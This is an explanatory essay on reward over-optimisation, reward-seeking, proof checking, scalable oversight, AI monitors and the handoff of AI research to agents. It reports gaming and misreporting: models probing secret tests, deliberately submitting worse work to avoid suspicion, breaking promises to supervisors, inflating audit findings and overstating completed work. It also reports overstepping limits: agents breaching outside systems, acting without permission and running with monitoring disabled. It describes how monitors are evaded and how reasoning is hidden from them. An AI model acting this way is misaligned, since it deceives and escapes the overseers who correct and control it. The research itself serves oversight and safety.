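Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model on preferences directly. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in *d* did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls.

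In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained the proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true quality they reached grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on improvement by about 40%. The pattern held even when random noise changed a third of the labels.

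Their theory also gives a rule for how hard to optimise, which is that the KL divergence should grow in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-*n* sampling, this means choosing from ten times as many answers calls for roughly ten times as many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training the language model itself.

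Maier and colleagues claim that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. This is too strong for best-of-*n* sampling against a small proxy, where the 2022 formula extrapolated well. But the 2022 researchers could consult their gold model whenever they liked. A developer who cares about people's real judgements has to keep collecting them as optimisation proceeds and stop when they no longer improve. People may need to read only a modest sample of outputs for this. Maier and colleagues also point out that a widely used system changes the world it learns from, as when recommendations alter people's habits, so the turning point may move.

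Developers can also use fresh judgements to retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it *k* times during reinforcement learning would raise the final true score by *βd* log *k*, if the coefficients stay the same each time. Regular correction helps for much the same reason in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a person keeps replacing an incomplete objective.

### Gaming by current models

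The language models in the 2022 experiment were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent models that try to manipulate theirs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. The evaluation organisation METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

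Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer looking for implausibly good results would therefore have missed the unauthorised access.

Højmark and colleagues also give rates. Partly trained versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, aimed their final actions at the *grader*, the automated process that scores them, in 39–42% of runs on tests designed to bring out this behaviour. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader without saying so in about 5% of sampled episodes. The two rates measure different things, so they don't form a trend, and neither shows how often people encounter gaming in ordinary use.

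### Reward-seeking across a training run

Turner argued that reward need not become a system's goal, but did not settle how often it does. This is hard to tell from a model's behaviour, because when the grader rewards the right thing, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Neither style was more correct (such as single or double quotation marks), so if both copies followed the grader, they were probably responding to what they believed it preferred.

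They applied this method to four stages of a single o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whichever authority the documents set against it. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed much less during training.

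In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, but less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. More optimisation seems to have made its honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This fits the view that wrong objectives are the danger, but it is also a problem for anyone relying on tests, because a model that behaves well when it expects a grader to reward honesty may behave differently when it expects no grader.

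The result may not apply to all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a pseudonymous researcher, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Why such traits spread

A trait can spread through training even if nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait becomes more common if answers that show it tend to score higher, even if the trait itself doesn't affect the score. In one simulation, the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that correlated with high quality spread, and one that correlated with low quality declined. A trait that no answer showed could not spread or decline, because training had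 nothing to select.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a related equation to forecast real training runs from how common a behaviour was beforehand and how much reward it brought. If 1% of answers show a fault at the start, and each round of training raises its odds by 10%, about half of the answers show it after 48 rounds and about 99% after 96. If only one answer in 10,000 shows the fault at the start, reviewers would almost certainly miss it in a sample, but it would still reach half of the answers after about 97 rounds, only twice as long, provided it occurs during training at all.

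Across 318 runs, the report's forecasts of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Its prediction that changing the reward would suppress misbehaviour was also correct. So the process that spreads a fault can also remove it, if developers know about the fault and can score it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader rewards could help with both software tests and chess problems, while a trick for passing one kind of software test earns nothing in chess. *Physics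 of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

If this is right, developers face a trade-off. They use varied training to make models generally useful, and it is also the obvious remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick. The same idea might help explain Olmo 3's result, if that model's training was less varied than o3's, but nobody has tested this.

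### Faults that pass the check

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising a model when a monitor detects gaming can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't notice. A monitor that works well early in training may miss nearly all the cheating later on, because the cheating that remains is the kind it can't detect, like the false claims that got past the shop's filter. A company that saw the number of detected cases fall couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model had stopped cheating or had learned to hide it.

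An accident at Anthropic may have made one of its models better at hiding forbidden behaviour. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, an article on the company's August 2026 risk report, explains that the scoring process repeatedly had access to models' private reasoning during reinforcement learning. This gave the models an incentive to write reasoning that would score well. The leak affected Claude Mythos Preview most, at a rate of up to 5.1%. This model was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning, though there may be other reasons for that.

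The same article describes a case in which a score failed to reveal a problem, even though no one was gaming it. Several Claude agents were working on a safety research task, sharing a notebook and submitting their results to an automated scoring system. One agent had misgivings about the task and decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones. It wrote its decision in the notebook, where other agents read it and did the same. The scores kept rising as usual. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

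The agents had written their decision down in plain language. People missed it because they hadn't looked, and a little reading was enough to correct that. Because the decision had spread from one agent to the others, anyone who read any of their recent notes would probably have found it. Agents that kept such decisions to themselves would have been much harder to catch.

### Fewer mistakes, and a different mix

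Better models also make fewer honest mistakes, as the rising accuracy in the tests by Narayanan's team suggests. A more capable program can therefore be safer overall even if it games its measure more. Suppose employees read everything and catch 70% of random faults but only 10% of selected ones:

| Faults per 1,000 changes | Older program | Better program |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 20 | 5 |
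| Selected faults | 1 | 4 |
| Random faults that escape | 6 | 1.5 |
| Selected faults that escape | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| **Total that escape** | **6.9** | **5.1** |

With these invented numbers, customers are better off with the better program unless it makes at least 35% more changes. But most of the faults that reach them are now selected ones, and more reading of the same kind would stop few of these. The published fault rates are too incomplete to show how quickly each kind of fault is changing in real models, so we can't tell whether those models have become safer in this way.

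OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the company's earlier models but worse in important ways. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was better than earlier OpenAI models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both habits could help a model score well on finishing tasks, so optimisation may have selected for them, though they could have other causes. OpenAI's own tests caught them before release, which also supports the view that oversight can correct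 a bad result.

Training can reduce bad behaviour too. OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning aimed at good traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved a model's results on a range of alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

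Hu and colleagues propose a method that avoids rewarding concealment. When a monitor detects cheating during training, they confine what the model learns from that episode to a separate set of parameters, which they later delete. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

Changing the scoring method can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI systems to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the researchers scored each investigation separately, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and including models with no hidden bad behaviour kept false alarms rare.

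Developers can also keep some tests out of training, so that a model gets no reward for passing them. But even these tests become less reliable if a company keeps building models until one passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company builds ten unsafe versions and releases the first that passes, there is a 65% chance that it will release an unsafe model, even though none of the ten trained on the test.

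## Can machines check what people no longer read?

If a company builds enough unsafe models, one may pass a safety test by luck. But Lean, the proof-checking language, should reject every wrong proof an AI system submits, even if it submits a million, because Lean checks every step against fixed rules. Few kinds of work have a test like that, so how much checking people can leave to machines depends on the work.

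### Proofs too long to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a version in Lean in 11 days. It is about 13 million lines long and contains 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

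Reading the proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 working days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already working on his own Lean version, had a computer check it instead. He reported on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that the proof was correct. He had already been 99.9% sure that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so he mainly learned about what machines can now do. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof.

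The next proof, which was even longer, showed that the list of finite simple groups is complete. A *group* is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff.

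### What people still have to read

Lean can't check whether a theorem's statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

This mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more misleading, because Lean will accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed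 otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper might assume that Lean had checked its main result.

People can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but the statement about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At a minute a line, checking these would take about 12 working days, compared with about 360 working years for the whole proof. Somebody still has to do those 12 days of work, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

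He thinks the agents' proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If they had left a sporadic group off the list, the theorem would have been false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it lets in extra groups, because such a definition would make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on the list.

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean code, Lean also doesn't check the written version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the system can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the company's written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but the mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse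 its steps.

### Errors in the published record

Translating the 15,000 pages into Lean exposed many errors that human reviewers had missed. Axiom reports that most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but that 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy.

The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

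So human checkers missed a broken step in a central proof for 40 years, although the conclusion was right. Mathematicians had other good reasons to believe the theorem, including decades of using it without finding a contradiction. A new result that few people have used doesn't have that support, so machine checking is probably more valuable there.

### When the proof checker is wrong

Lean's core program, or *kernel*, can have faults too. In July 2026, a bug caused it to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The developers produced a fix an hour after somebody reported the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean.

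A second, independently written checker had also accepted the false proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel, and doubts that such checkers are worth the trouble. De Moura disagrees. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the second program's developers had already fixed theirs, so people using the current version would have been safe. Paulson is still right about the track record, but kernel errors have been so rare that independent checkers have had few chances to catch one.

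Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which has a machine-checked proof of consistency. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and doesn't cover faults in the software used to build and run the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by the checker's creator, recounts how mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring, because an agent under pressure to produce proofs would have a reason to try.

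### AI reviewers of code

Most software has no formal specification to check it against. Tests catch some faults, and AI reviewers can look for others.

At Anthropic, Claude automatically reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. When the company ran the same review on past changes, it found that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. That is a useful improvement because the company's other checks had missed these bugs.

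The clothing shop shows what such a reviewer could add. At 400 changes a day, the program makes 8 faults, and each method of review lets some of them through:

| Who reviews the changes | Faults escaping per day |
|---|---|
| Employees read 100 and catch 70% of the faults in them | 6.6 |
| An AI reviewer reads all 400 and catches a third of the faults | 5.3 |
| Both, with the AI reviewer catching a third of what employees miss | 4.4 |

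The AI reviewer is less than half as likely as the employees to spot a fault in a change it reads, but it catches more faults overall because it reads every change. Even when both check the changes, about nine times as many faults are missed as when the program made 80 changes a day and employees read them all.

Anthropic's figure may not apply to its new code. The company's engineers wrote the code in the retrospective test, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code the company merges. A Claude reviewer may overlook the same things as a Claude author. The test also covered only bugs that had caused an incident, and some of the most serious bugs may not have caused one yet.

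The figure also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that flagged every change would catch every bug, but engineers would soon ignore it. A more informative test would be to plant known bugs in AI-written code, then count both the bugs the reviewer finds and the sound changes it flags. People from outside the company should choose the bugs, since the company's own staff might overlook the same kinds of bugs as the reviewer.

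Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether its coding sessions succeed. By this measure, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the exact figure depends on a judge that may have the same idea of good work as the model that did the work.

### Overseeing a stronger system

A business strategy or a policy report may have no proof to check and no test to run. Somebody has to judge the work, and the system that produced it may be more capable than the judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* by having language models play four games. In each game, a "Guard" model tried to oversee a "Houdini" model, which tried to defeat the oversight. The games were a debate before a judge, the party game Mafia, a search for a flaw hidden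 in code, and a war game about an AI system trying to escape control.

The researchers measured ability with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If one player's rating is *D* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>).

A player has a one in two chance of beating an equally rated opponent and a one in 11 chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for general ability and a separate rating for its skill in each role. They found that skill at a game stayed flat while models were too weak to play it properly, rose with general ability, and levelled off when further ability no longer helped.

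They then used these results to calculate how well oversight would work in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which in turn oversees a stronger one still. For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they found these success rates:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
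| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Even the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time.

Whether extra stages help depends on how much easier it is to oversee than to evade oversight. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the overall gap is 400 points, the stages divide it equally, and every stage has to succeed:

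| Number of stages | Overseer has no advantage | Overseer has an advantage worth 300 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |

When the checker has no advantage, each extra stage makes things worse because it adds another place for the chain to fail. When the checker has an advantage of 300 points, two stages do better than one, but four do worse than either. Using each generation of AI to supervise the next therefore requires tasks where checking is much easier than deceiving the checker, and even then the number of useful stages is limited.

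These games are a severe test because the Houdini always tries to win and the overseer gets only one chance. A real system that misbehaves repeatedly gives its overseers more chances. If they have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, they have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. That would be enough to discover a system that often fakes its test results, but not to prevent a single act that does irreversible harm.

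### Better supervisors and biased helpers

Researchers may find better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on this problem. The researchers measured how far each method raised the strong model's performance from the weak supervisor's level towards the level the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of this difference in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. For example, if the weak supervisor were 60% accurate and the strong model reached 80% when trained on correct answers, the human researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

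The method greatly improved results on the problem, but it didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The researchers could score the results precisely because they already had the correct answers, which real supervisors often lack.

People can also judge difficult work with an AI assistant's help, but the assistant may have its own preferences. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than that figure suggests. But the trial shows why a second assistant with the opposite instructions, as in debate, could be useful.

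### AI monitors of AI agents

AI companies run far more agents than their staff could watch, so they use other AI systems, called *monitors*, to read records of what the agents did, called *transcripts*, and flag anything suspicious. Based on Anthropic's reports, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of these.

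The monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Since they flag one or two in every thousand, the monitors must read between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then choose 50 to read. That is about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions went forward for review. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's apparently lower one, because a session can go forward for review without a person reading it in full.

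Reading only a small share of transcripts isn't by itself a failure. Suppose that 100 of 50 million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour. If people read 50 at random, they have about one chance in 10,000 of seeing any of it. But if the monitors flag 90 of the 100, and a second filter puts half of those among the 50 that people read, people will see 45 serious cases.

People could still miss many serious cases if such cases were more common. If the 100,000 flagged transcripts included 500 serious cases, people who read 50 transcripts would see at most a tenth of them. Reading more flagged transcripts also wouldn't reveal the cases the monitors missed. To look for those, people would have to sample unflagged transcripts, which has the same weakness as sampling the shop's listings. A clean sample of 3,000 would still allow up to 50,000 bad transcripts in 50 million.

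The share of misbehaviour that the whole system catches is therefore much more informative than the share that people read. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how well their monitors and human reviewers together detect problems, and how quickly they review and fix them. Planted cases could help measure detection here too.

### How well the monitors work

Some evidence on detection comes from Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. MINT Research's newsletter *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that standard automated audits after training missed the misalignment, scoring the model much like the one it started from. But Anthropic's routine monitors, run over the record of its training, flagged 97% of the training environments in which it had cheated at least 1% of the time.

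This was a fairly easy case, because the model described its cheating in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The 97% also refers to whole environments, so the monitors may have missed many individual instances. If the model cheats ten times in an environment and a monitor detects each instance 30% of the time, the monitor has a 97% chance of detecting at least one. A 30% detection rate would then be enough for developers to find environments that need repair, but not for a monitor to stop each harmful action before it takes effect.

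A monitor can also be weaker than the agent it watches. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor watched a strong agent better when it had more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. A company can therefore improve its monitoring by spending more on it, but the expense gives it a reason to monitor less.

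In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for its successor, so companies need to measure it again for each new model.

Good monitors also help only if someone runs them. During a 2026 evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the public account in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), monitors that read the agents' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running them during the evaluation.

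## Does the gap lead to loss of control when AI builds AI?

If an oversight gap can lead to loss of control, it is probably most likely to do so when AI builds AI. Unread output at an AI company may include the code, training data and test results for the next model, which may then help to build the one after that. An unnoticed fault could therefore spread to later models, whereas a false listing in the clothing shop can mislead customers but doesn't affect how later listings are written.

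### Handing over work, review and decisions

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research called the transfer of AI research from people to AI agents *handoff*. They divide it into three parts. The first is the work itself, such as writing research code and preparing training data. The second is review, in which agents check and monitor other agents. The third is decisions, which range from choosing experiments to approving a costly training run or the release of a model. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without any person directing, doing, reviewing or authorising the work. AI companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

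Amdahl's law implies that the more of AI development a company hands over to AI, the more it gains from handing over the next part. So far, companies have handed over most of the work and much of the review, but people still set the overall direction and approve the most important decisions.

One reason may be that agents are still poor at choosing what to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models for METR on tasks, some of which required judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

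Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had various models propose a next step instead. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session turned out, compared these proposals with what the researcher did. It rated the proposal from the company's best model of November 2025 as better 51% of the time, and the one from its best model of April 2026 as better 64% of the time. Because the company picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers.

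A complete handoff to AI would not necessarily mean loss of control. If agents did all of a company's work, its directors might still be able to switch them off. But the directors could easily lose track of what the agents were doing, like the patients in Wiener's comparison, whose muscles work but who can't tell where their limbs are.

Pistillo and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* is an event too small to do great damage, such as an agent deleting a file against instructions. *Bounded* loss of control could cause great damage or suffering, but people can still contain it, though perhaps with great effort or expense. *Strict* loss of control is the kind that people can't contain.

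### How a flaw could pass to successors

Pistillo and colleagues fear that handoff could start a "misalignment cycle". An agent with the wrong goals helps train its successor and passes those goals on, for example by tampering with the training data. It might also sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The company then puts the successor to work on the next model. If each generation is more capable than the last, it can do more harm and may be better at hiding it.

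Whether such a cycle takes hold depends on how many flawed models the company catches. Suppose a sound model has a 10% chance of producing a flawed successor, and a flawed model has a 90% chance. The company tests every successor and repairs the flawed ones it catches before they help build anything. The middle column shows the share of models still flawed after testing, once that share has settled over many generations. The last column shows what the share would be if flaws didn't pass on and every successor had a 10% chance of being flawed.

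| Share of flawed successors that the company catches | Models still flawed if flaws pass on | Models still flawed if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 8% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% | 9% |
| None | 50% | 10% |

Inheritance makes flawed models several times as common when the checks are poor, but it hardly matters when they are good, because the company then repairs most flawed models before they can pass on their flaws. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the most worrying part of the argument, that each flawed generation may be harder to catch than the last. If that happened, the company would move down the table over time, and its test results might not show it.

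### Which links have evidence behind them

Pistillo and colleagues label their diagram of the cycle "illustrative". That is the right word, because the evidence for its links varies a good deal:

| Link in the argument | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents do most of the work | Company figures, such as Claude writing over 90% of the code that Anthropic merges |
| People review very little of what agents do | Company figures on monitoring |
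| Agents sometimes act against their developers' wishes | Several incidents in 2026 |
| Tests can miss a misaligned model | The experiment with the deliberately misaligned Hacker-Opus |
| Agents could secretly run other agents | METR's judgement |
| A misaligned agent corrupts its successor | Inference |
| The flaw gets worse with each generation | Inference |

After studying internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. This conclusion is about what agents could do, but Pistillo and colleagues mention something close to an actual rogue deployment, in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

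The argument depends most on one model passing its goals to its successor, and this step has the least support. The scoring accident that may have made one of Anthropic's models better at hiding forbidden behaviour doesn't show that an earlier model passed on its goals.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time.

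To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic rated its work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, "AI leads", they complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. AI led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at "AI collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous.

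Claude produced most of these ratings. If newer versions of Claude give Claude more credit, the share could rise without any change in the work. People could test for this by rating a sample of tasks themselves without knowing which month each came from.

Another problem, raised in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and AI leads one. The team then adds 34 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, all led by AI. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, although people do as much work as before. Some of Anthropic's extra work is like this. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years.

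According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

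The two companies' figures on human involvement are closer than they look. People at Anthropic supervise and approve even the work that AI leads, so by Google DeepMind's standard much of that work might also count as needing a person. The companies seem to differ on speed, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

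Google DeepMind's account soon changed. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. The article uses it to describe AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is a much weaker claim than AI building its successors alone. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models. If so, the lab has begun to hand some decisions to AI, though letting agents choose small experiments would be very different from letting them start a major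 training run.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, on a workshop it held in 2025, describes two interpretations of such developments. Some observers see them as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with an acceleration too rapid for people to follow, while others see them as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Kavukcuoglu's remark is compatible with both interpretations.

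### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project thinks full automation is close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

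Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR thought progress had become roughly 2 times as fast, wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2<sup>0.8</sup>. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end, so the uncertainty is large.

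Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. It was reasonable for the group to change its mind quickly, but the change also shows how poorly its model had predicted even the next few months. The group's new methods mostly give dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic.

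One method extends the trend in Anthropic's automation levels, but the result depends heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% the following February, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 92%.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a November debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work by Erdil and Barnett in noting that a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

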